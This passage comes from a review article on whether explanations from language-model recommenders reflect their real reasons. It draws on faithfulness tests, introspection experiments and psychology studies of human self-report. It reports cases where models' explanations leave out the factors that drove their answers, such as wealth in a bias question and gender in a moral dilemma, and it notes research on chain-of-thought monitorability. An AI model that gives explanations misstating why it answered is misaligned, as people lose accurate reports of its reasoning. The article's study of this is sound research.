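2. The helper rewrites the question several times, each time removing one concept or changing its value and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers the original question and each rewritten one 50 times, explaining itself every time.
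4. The researchers measure how much each change shifts the answers. This is the concept's causal effect.
5. The helper reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as an influence. This is its explanation-implied effect.
6. The researchers calculate the correlation between the two effects across the concepts.

For question x and concept C, the causal effect is

CE(x, C) = average over changed values c′ of D( P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

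where P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A correlation of 1 means that the model mentions concepts in proportion to their effects. A negative correlation means that it tends to mention the ones that matter least. Most questions contain only a few concepts, which makes a single correlation unreliable, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

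They tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The table gives the average faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

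The intervals are too wide to rank the models, and individual questions are more revealing. In one BBQ question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say which man is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Without the information about their wealth, it often picked the man who asked for help, so the ambiguity it cited can't have been the whole reason for its caution. Matton and colleagues suspect that the caution came from safety training, which teaches models to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity.

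GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although it mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28, in only 2% of its explanations. It scored well because it always mentioned the men's tasks, which had a slightly larger effect. A model can therefore score well while rarely mentioning a factor that has a large effect on its answers. A recommender that always cited genre and never cited price could score equally well if genre had a slightly larger effect than price.

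Across the BBQ questions, both GPT models nearly always cited people's behaviour and hardly ever their identity, regardless of how much each had measurably affected the answers. Their explanations seem to follow a fixed standard for what counts as a good reason. On medical questions, explanations also left out influential factors, with no obvious social motive for the omission. When Claude chose a treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

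The method shares some weaknesses with masking tests on rankers. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated and that the helper sometimes makes mistakes when rewriting.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that if an explanation gives a model's real criteria, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions.

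One of their tasks is to predict whether an employee will soon leave a company. The model under test reads a profile (a married woman under 30 in research and development, on a low salary, who does no overtime), answers and explains. The researchers then take another profile from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Five other language models predict how the first model will answer for this second employee. They do so once knowing only its original answer, and once with its explanation as well. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

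NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, because they have removed a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on topics including employee departures, a bank's marketing campaign, heart disease and moral dilemmas. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

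Any sensible explanation might help, though, even one from a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the leading models in each family, NSG ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with their own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack.

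The advantage is consistent but small, and about nine tenths of the gain remained after the substitution. The explanations could still be true, because models that learned from similar text may use similar criteria, so one explanation can be true of both. But most of the gain is not evidence that a model can access its own reasons. A separate explainer given only a recommender's inputs and output might provide much of the same benefit.

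Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

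The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, so a good result on one subject is weak evidence of a good result on another. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two profiles differed in education or occupation, but no more common than usual when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complex criteria into words, and were not covering up bias. The BBQ results suggest the opposite, but BBQ's questions are designed to provoke bias.

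Changing one concept at a time can identify a factor that influenced the answer but is missing from the explanation, while predicting answers to real profiles can reveal whether an explanation captures how several features work together. With real profiles, however, if two employees differ in both salary and seniority, an explanation that cites salary can lead to the right prediction even if it was seniority that influenced the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations improved predictions by both people and language models, but that the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

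### Whether the tests suit language models

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness, most of which alter a model's input, are unsuitable for language models that explain themselves. It gives three reasons:

- The same prompt can produce different answers, so a new answer after an edit may be chance.
- Trivial changes such as a missing comma can alter an answer, so a shift needn't come from the concept that the researcher meant to change.
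- A model may ignore the altered input and answer from background knowledge, or refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural.

Researchers can control for much of the effect of these problems. To address the first problem, Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question. Mayne and colleagues instead estimated how well an ideal predictor could do, given that the models sometimes contradict themselves. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for the largest Gemma 3 model. The models' actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so chance accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

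Mayne and colleagues also repeated their tests with differently worded prompts and reached the same conclusions, which partly answers the second objection. A more direct answer would be to reword each question without changing any concept, then compare the resulting shift with the shift from changing a concept.

Using real data best addresses the worry about unnatural inputs. The second employee in each of Mayne and colleagues' pairs has a combination of features that occurred in the data, whereas the *Walk the Talk?* method produced medically inconsistent patients when Mayne and colleagues tried it on breast cancer records. As for models that ignore the input, the position paper itself accepts that an explanation is unfaithful if the prediction stays the same without the features it cites. This is mostly right, except when another feature is enough to produce the same answer. The paper doesn't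 discuss tests like Mayne and colleagues' in any detail, because it treats predictability as based on faithfulness and plausibility.

Asking a model to explain its prediction can change that prediction, so a recommender that gives reasons may behave differently from one that only ranks. A shop testing its explanations should therefore use the same prompt that generates its customers' recommendations.

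### Reporting preferences that researchers planted

The position paper also argues that models probably cannot introspect at all, because they have no access to the process that produces their answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this on models that predict preferences. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might want low ceilings and care little about floor space. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without stating the weights.

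The models learned to choose much as the shoppers would. Plunkett and colleagues used a fresh set of each model's choices to infer how heavily it weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. It couldn't look back at its choices, and it couldn't guess the weights from common sense because they were random. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and those inferred from their choices.

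| What the model reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its own assumptions about new shoppers | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Its own assumptions about new shoppers, after the same kind of training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not learned the shoppers' preferences, were asked the same questions, and their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models used. So the trained models could report something about how they chose. Training on accurate reports also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new shoppers, whose preferences the models had to assume. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the situation of an ordinary recommender, which has to guess what a customer cares about. For comparison, the highest correlation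 that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The models may still not be observing their decisions. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that accurate reports could come from stored self-knowledge, a possibility Plunkett and colleagues accept. A model might learn "Macbeth likes low ceilings" along with the habit of choosing low ceilings, and later repeat it. Stored knowledge might be enough for a recommender to describe a customer's usual preferences, but it would help less in explaining a single recommendation that the model made because the item came first in the prompt.

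Learning to predict choices also doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned the choices well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the weights they used and the planted ones. Only the largest began to report its weights accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights ended up negatively correlated with the weights the models used. Many of the fine-tuned recommenders and simulated shoppers described earlier are about this size.

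In another training run of the 32-billion-parameter model, its choices became accurate well before its reports did. Partway through training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improved because the preferences moved to earlier layers of the network, where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could use them. Their evidence is that a 14-billion-parameter model, which normally reported its preferences badly, did much better when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. If this holds for real customers' data, developers could improve a recommender's explanations without any true explanations to train on.

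### From quiz questions to customers

Researchers could apply the *Walk the Talk?* method to a language-model recommender by changing one fact about a customer or product, rerunning the recommendation many times, and counting how often the explanation cites that fact. But the method covers only concepts that appear in the prompt, so it would miss facts the model learned in training, such as a film's fame. Reports of general weights have a similar gap, because the researchers supply the list of attributes and the model only assigns their weights.

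Writing the reason before the choice doesn't ensure that the reason fully explains the choice. *Why Thinking Hurts* (2026) argues that recommenders that reason before choosing can rely too heavily on their own text and underuse the customer's history. The text then influences the choice, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote it. As models improve, written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how they reach their answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining makes them better at predicting text.

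A model simulating a user can describe that user correctly and still choose for other reasons. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user had no preference about, for example, colour, then changed only an unrelated trait, such as the user's attitude to risk. Depending on the model, choices that should have stayed the same shifted noticeably in 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios, some about colours and some about sounds, even though the models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference. In a related experiment, simulated investors with no colour preference chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, whose brochures had randomly assigned colours. The share choosing the volatile fund was 95.0 percentage points higher among risk-seeking investors than among cautious ones when its brochure was vivid and the other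 muted, but only 69.5 points higher when the colours were reversed. The colours affected the choices of Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B even though both models correctly reported the lack of a colour preference at least 97% of the time.

Asking a simulated user about its preferences therefore tests whether the model has understood the prompt, not what drives its choices. Ren and colleagues blocked the models from accessing the description of the changed trait while comparing the options. This removed 72% to 88% of the unwanted shift in choices, so access to the description at that stage is a likely cause. But the block also made the models worse at acting on that trait when they should.

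A model could describe its own reasons perfectly and still be wrong about a shopper who bought a sunscreen for the discount. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the researchers planted the weights that define Macbeth's preferences, so they can check the model's explanations against those preferences as well as against the model's own choices. Researchers have no such weights for a real customer. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) compared simulated reasons with those of 94 people judging sunscreens and found that the simulated reasons often repeated the product's sales pitch.

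## Experiments on how well people know their own reasons

Researchers usually judge whether a rationale gives the real reason for a person's choice by comparing it with the person's own explanation. If they asked the sunscreen shopper why she bought the sunscreen and she mentioned the discount, they would mark the natural-ingredients caption wrong. This works only if people know what drove their choices. Psychologists have tested that since the 1970s, often by changing something that affects a choice and then asking people why they chose as they did. People tend to be right about influences they noticed and would expect to matter, and they are often wrong about others.

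### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

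The pairs were identical, so their quality cannot explain why people preferred one end of the table. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. An item's position in a recommender's list could similarly lead a customer to buy it, even if the customer never mentions position as a reason.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students giving the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said Tide, students mentioned that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall them. The remarks about mothers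 may well have been true, but they can't explain the doubling, because students who hadn't memorised the cue presumably had mothers who used Tide just as often.

People also cited factors that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact.

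Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own choices by judging which causes are plausible, using shared theories about behaviour, rather than by remembering how they decided. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had never seen the application guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The table gives the correlations.

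| Quality rated | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact values mean little, but participants and observers clearly gave similar answers, whether or not the answers were right. Participants were accurate about intelligence, where most people have a good idea of what ought to matter, and observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Mayne and colleagues applied much the same standard to language models when they replaced each model's explanations with another model's.

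Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that in some experiments the reason people gave may have mattered more than the influence the researchers were testing. The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about why they make ordinary choices, but not how often this happens.

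*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that researchers have misread the stockings experiment by confusing the process of deciding, which people can introspect on, with the causes of that process. A passer-by might correctly report comparing the stockings and finding the last pair the nicest, without knowing why it seemed nicest. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't make people's reports a safe standard for user-side faithfulness, because the drivers of a choice are causes, which people may not know.

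### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once and no more than 26% by any measure, including an interview at the end. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

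Most participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few seemed to remember their original reason, and praised, for example, the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Raters scored all the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion without knowing which ones followed a swap. The scores did not differ between swapped and real choices.

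In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment with 180 shoppers at a Swedish supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, then sampled it again and explained their preference. The jars had a lid at each end and a different product in each half, so the experimenter could turn a jar over and give the shopper the product they had rejected. Shoppers noticed 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps at once. The totals were 33.3% and 32.2% including swaps that shoppers claimed afterwards to have noticed and those where they remarked that the taste or smell had changed. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps in total. Half of the shoppers knew they would take home the product they chose, but this did not make them more likely to notice a swap, and with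 tea they noticed less often than the others (19.6% against 46.3%).

Later experiments have reproduced the effect, although its size depends on whether researchers count only the swaps people notice at once or also those they notice later. In a computerised version with participants in Singapore, reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people noticed 16.9% of swaps at once. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants noticed 18.9% at once but 60.9% at some point.

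Some of this gap may come from people who notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer experiments with 64 people and later asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and afterwards identified 83% of the ones they had not mentioned. With black-and-white faces, they identified only 29% of the unmentioned swaps. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened after swaps even when they said nothing. Many explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

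Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not mention. That figure is rough, because someone could work out at the end which pictures were wrong without having noticed at the time. It also may not apply to the card trick or the jam jars, where a swap is harder to dismiss as a computer error. But it is a strong reason to doubt that people are as blind to their own choices as the early detection rates suggest.

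People can easily explain a choice they did not make. This finding still holds, and it is the more important one for rationales. In the experiment with colour photographs, ten participants never mentioned a swap at the time, and eight of them later said that they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They may have been going along with what they took to be the task, but their explanations would have looked like any others in a dataset. In the 2005 experiment, explanations of swapped and real choices received similar ratings, which suggests that filtering out vague or hesitant explanations would not remove the false ones. These results do not prove that people's reasons for their real choices are false, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise only as a radical reading of their results.

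### When people report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the reliability of a report depends on how and when researchers ask for it. In their theory, people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in their short-term memory. People who think aloud during a task report this information as they use it, but those who have to explain their behaviour afterwards may have forgotten the relevant information or never attended to it, and will fill the gap by inference. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card, and they placed the card inconsistently with that rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

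Ericsson and Simon find three problems with the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. People could answer many of the questions without consulting their memory. The delay before the question was often long enough for people to forget. And some questions were about things that had never been in anyone's memory, such as why a person behaved differently from people in another group, or what the person would have done under other conditions. The delay problem hardly applies to the stockings experiment, because interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice. But Nisbett and Wilson agree that delay makes reports worse, and expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time. This is a reason to be cautious about product reviews, which people may write weeks after buying.

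The last of the three problems affects any attempt to learn what drove a choice by asking the person who made it. The sunscreen shopper never saw the sunscreen at full price, so she can't remember what she would have done then and must infer whether the discount drove her purchase. If she had been thinking aloud and said "30% off, good", the recording would be strong evidence that she noticed the discount and reasonable evidence that it mattered to her. But if she never thought about the sunscreen's place at the top of the list, the recording would contain nothing about it. Think-aloud recordings, which Lu and colleagues recommend for training simulated interviewees, are therefore a better record of what shoppers considered than of everything that influenced them.

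The best recent evidence that people can report what drives their choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In two of their experiments, participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which the researchers varied from choice to choice. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights for each person. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one experiment, 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 in a third experiment with real films.

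About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists guessed an average of 0.44 for the homes, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard by showing observers all of another person's choices and paying them for accurate estimates of that person's weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly below those of the people who had made the choices. So participants knew something about their own choices that an observer could not work out from the record. A language model with a customer's purchase history is in much the same position as these observers, but its data are usually far less informative than 100 carefully designed choices.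 A customer's own account can therefore add something the model could not infer.

The conditions favoured accurate reports, though, because every influence that participants had to report was in a table in front of them, and they had been told to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that less explicit influences may be harder to report, and suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate. The reports covered general weights over 100 choices, so they don't show how well people can explain a single purchase.

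These results are compatible with the stockings experiment because, even in 1977, participants were accurate about influences that were obvious and plausible. The sunscreen discount is both, since the shop displays it and people know that discounts increase sales. The shopper would probably report it correctly if asked soon enough. The shopper would be more likely to miss an effect of the sunscreen's place in the list, which is much more like the effect of the stockings' position.

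### Measuring drivers without asking

A conjoint experiment measures what drives people's choices without relying on their own explanations. Researchers set each product's attributes at random, show people pairs of products, and record which one each person picks. Because the attributes vary independently, price is unrelated to quality. If people pick cheaper products more often, on average, the lower price must be the cause. Morris and colleagues used the same logic to estimate how much weight their participants gave each attribute.

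Suppose many shoppers choose between pairs of sunscreens. A coin toss sets the price of each bottle at $8 or $12, and another sets its quality rating at four or five stars. The table shows invented figures for how often shoppers picked each kind of bottle when it appeared.

| | Five stars | Four stars |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 70% | 62% |
| $12 | 38% | 30% |

To find the effect of price, average each row and subtract:

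(70 + 62)/2 − (38 + 30)/2 = 66 − 34 = 32 percentage points

The effect of quality comes from the columns:

(70 + 38)/2 − (62 + 30)/2 = 54 − 46 = 8 percentage points

Price therefore affected choices four times as much as quality did. Suppose the researchers ask everyone for their main reason, and 70% say quality while 20% say price. Some of those who say quality may be right about themselves, but most cannot be. Someone who always decides on the rating picks a five-star bottle whenever its rival has four stars and about half the time when the ratings are equal, which is 75% of the time overall. The same person picks a four-star bottle 25% of the time, a gap of 50 points. If 70% of people decided this way and the rest ignored the rating, the effect of quality would be 0.7 × 50 = 35 points, but the measured effect was 8 points.

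The comparison between price and quality holds only for the values the researchers used. If the prices had been $8 and $8.50, price would have mattered less. Some people may also have meant that they would never buy a bad sunscreen. That could be true, but the experiment couldn't test it because no bottle had fewer than four stars. A conjoint experiment can measure an attribute's effect only if the researchers vary that attribute, so they would have to shuffle the bottles' positions to find a position effect like the one with the stockings.

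As with the gambles, averages can hide differences between people. Researchers can estimate each person's weights by giving them many choices, as Morris and colleagues did. But even these weights describe how someone tends to choose in the experiment, which may differ from how they choose in a shop.

### Models that learn people's explanations

In the invented experiment, a simulated user that always gave quality as its reason would match 70% of the shoppers' own accounts. It would score far better than one that always said price on a test that treats those accounts as the truth, even though price had four times the effect. The simulated user's rationale and the shopper's account can agree because both come from the same widespread belief about why people buy sunscreen.

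A language model trained on such accounts would learn to give quality as the reason. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but mistakes that come from a shared theory would not, so collecting more accounts would only teach the model the theory more thoroughly. The same is true of any dataset of users' stated reasons, including reasons written after a rating. The model might learn the theory even without special training, because the text it has already seen is full of people explaining their behaviour. Nisbett and Bellows's observers came close to participants' reports after reading only short descriptions of the facts.

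Researchers can check for this by asking people to guess a shopper's reason from the product alone. If a model's rationales match shoppers' accounts no better than these guesses do, the match is no evidence that the model has learned anything about individual shoppers. A stricter test would vary prices at random, ask both the shoppers and the model for reasons, and look at the cases where the shoppers' accounts disagree with the measured effects of price. In those cases, a model that has learned what drives choices should give reasons that match the measured effects, while a model that has learned only people's shared beliefs about why they buy things will repeat the shoppers' mistakes.

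## Comparisons with reasons collected from users

Shops' logs don't record why people made their choices, so researchers need other data to check a rationale against a person's own reason. Two public datasets, REASONER and OPeRA, include such reasons. For REASONER, people picked the features that made them want to watch a video. For OPeRA, Amazon shoppers explained why they had just clicked or scrolled when a browser plugin interrupted them. People can be wrong about their reasons, but they gave these around the time of the choice, unlike those in most reviews. Language models' rationales seem to resemble people's reasons only loosely. The resemblance is hard to measure because the usual scores can be higher for an opposite reason than for the same reason in different words.

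### Reasons picked before and after watching

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *REASONER*, built a website that recommended videos of up to three minutes, and paid about 3,000 people $8 each to use it. The site chose the videos at random and offered them three at a time, for at least six rounds. With each video it displayed the title, a short introduction, five still pictures and a list of tags taken from the maker's labels and viewers' comments. For each video, a user went through four steps:

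1. She looked at this information and decided whether she would like to watch.
2. Before the video played, she picked the features that were her reasons for that decision, or typed her own answer if none of them fitted.
3. She watched the video, even if she had said she didn't want to.
4. She rated it from 1 to 5, wrote a comment, and picked the features that were most informative and those she was most satisfied with.

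The dataset covers 2,997 users, 4,672 videos and 6,115 tags. Because users picked tags both before and after watching, it shows how far people's reasons for a choice differ from their later opinions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tags on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a user picks three tags before and three after, and two are the same, J is 2/4 = 0.5. The average similarity was only 0.364 between people's reasons for watching and the features that satisfied them, and 0.423 between their reasons and the features they found informative. This supports the earlier objection to using reviews as target explanations. But some of the mismatch must come from the different wording of the questions, and some from people answering inconsistently. The researchers repeated certain questions to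 catch careless users, but they don't report how much the repeated answers overlapped, which would be a useful baseline.

The reasons for watching also explain a decision with no consequences, since users had to watch every video anyway. Someone who spends money or an evening on a choice may weigh things differently. The quality checks could distort the reasons too. Five students read the records and voted to remove those in which a user's answers seemed unreasonable when taken together. This removes careless answers but may also remove true reasons that look odd.

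Chen, Zhang and colleagues then tested ten older recommenders that predict tags and ratings without a large language model. The results bear on whether accurate predictions imply accurate reasons:

| System | Match with users' reasons for watching (F1, higher is better) | Error in predicted rating (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SULM | 42.6 | 1.78 |
| LRPPM | 37.2 | 1.22 |
| MTER | 8.2 | 1.29 |

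Of the ten systems, SULM was the best at identifying users' stated reasons but mediocre at predicting ratings. MTER predicted ratings almost as well as the best system but hardly ever identified the reasons. A system can therefore predict how much people will like a video without identifying why they say they want to watch it.

Because the recommendations were random, a researcher could estimate which tags made people more likely to want to watch a video, and compare those with the tags people gave as reasons. This would be a stronger test because it would compare reported reasons with behaviour instead of with other reports. Each video's tags come as a bundle, so their effects would be harder to separate than in a conjoint experiment.

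### Reasons typed while shopping

*OPeRA* comes closer to ordinary shopping. Participants installed a Chrome plugin and used Amazon as usual for four weeks. After certain actions, the plugin had an 8% chance of opening a pop-up with a relevant question, such as "Why did you click on this product?" after a click or "What are you looking for?" after scrolling.

Asking immediately helps because the shopper has had little time to forget. But shoppers still have to explain an action after taking it, and according to Ericsson and Simon, asking for an explanation invites people to infer a reason if they don't remember one. Participants also had a financial motive to type something, since they earned $5 for each week in which they completed a shopping session with a purchase and answered at least two pop-ups, plus a $10 bonus for four such weeks in a row. Their answers averaged fewer than six words.

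The released data contain 604 rationales from 692 sessions by 51 shoppers. Another version of the paper reports 721 rationales from 740 sessions by 54 shoppers. Most experiments use a filtered set that leaves out scrolling and page navigation. *Customer-R1*, a 2025 paper on a method for training simulated shoppers, reports that the filtered set has 5,856 actions and 207 rationales, about one rationale for every 28 actions.

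Few of those reasons concern a purchase. In a processed version with 278 rationales, 22 explain a click on a purchase button, and the rest explain other clicks, such as opening a product page or choosing a colour. The plugin did not cover the checkout page, so a "purchase" means a click on a button such as "buy now". If the sunscreen shopper had taken part, she would probably have bought the sunscreen without seeing a pop-up question about her reason.

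The participants were also unrepresentative of shoppers in general. The researchers recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. *Customer-Agent* (2026), a study of long shopping histories, criticises the dataset because its users have similar incomes and shopping habits.

### Predicting the action and the reason

*OPeRA* tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 90 sessions by 15 shoppers. Each model received the earlier actions in the session, the pages, any reasons the shopper had typed, and a persona, which is a profile based on a survey and sometimes an interview. It had to predict the next action exactly. The researchers then removed the persona, and after that the reasons as well. The paper's more detailed set of results covers 902 actions:

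| Model | Persona and reasons | Reasons only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.51% | 22.06% | 21.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.75% | 15.52% | 15.74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.75% | 10.08% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31% | 8.31% | 8.76% |

The last two columns differ only in whether they include the shoppers' real reasons, which had no clear effect. With the reasons, GPT-4.1 got seven more of the 902 actions right and Claude six more, while DeepSeek-R1 got two fewer and Llama four fewer. In the paper's other set of results, removing the reasons lowered three models' scores by 0.45 to 1.13 percentage points and left the fourth's unchanged. The paper concludes that past reasons are important for predicting the next action, which is too strong a claim for such small differences.

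There are only 207 rationales across 527 sessions, so most sessions have none, and for most predictions the researchers had no rationale to remove. The results therefore also don't show that real reasons are useless for prediction. A fair test would use only actions that follow a recorded reason.

In a second task, which covered only 48 actions, the models had to produce the action and the shopper's reason together. The researchers measured how similar each generated reason was to the one the shopper had typed, using BERTScore and ROUGE-L, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

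| Model | Correct action | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.08% | 84.80 | 11.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.75% | 83.41 | 10.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.50% | 84.08 | 8.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.33% | 70.07 | 9.85 |

In one set of the paper's results, all four models predicted actions better when they also wrote reasons than when they predicted actions alone. The paper suggests that writing a reason helped, but the two tests covered different actions. The dataset has no reasons for typed searches, which a model must reproduce word for word, so the 48 actions with reasons were probably easier to predict.

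Seeing a shopper's earlier reasons didn't clearly help the models write rationales more like the shopper's own. When the researchers removed those reasons after already removing the persona, BERTScore rose for three of the four models and ROUGE-L rose for two. With 48 cases, these changes could easily be due to chance.

### What similarity scores miss

Neither score in the table measures how often a model gave the shopper's reason. The scores seem to conflict on whether the models succeeded, since one is about 84 out of 100 and the other is about 11.

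ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the score is

P = L / length of the generated text
R = L / length of the real text
F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a shopper typed "I chose it because it was cheap". If a model writes "I chose it because it was expensive", six of its seven words match hers and it scores 0.86, or 86 on the scale above. If another model writes "The low price sold me", no words match and it scores 0, although only this sentence gives her reason.

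A difference in length between the two reasons also lowers F. If a shopper types five words and a model writes 25 that include all five in order, P is 0.2, R is 1 and F is 0.33. Low ROUGE-L scores on OPeRA may therefore partly reflect how briefly people answer pop-ups.

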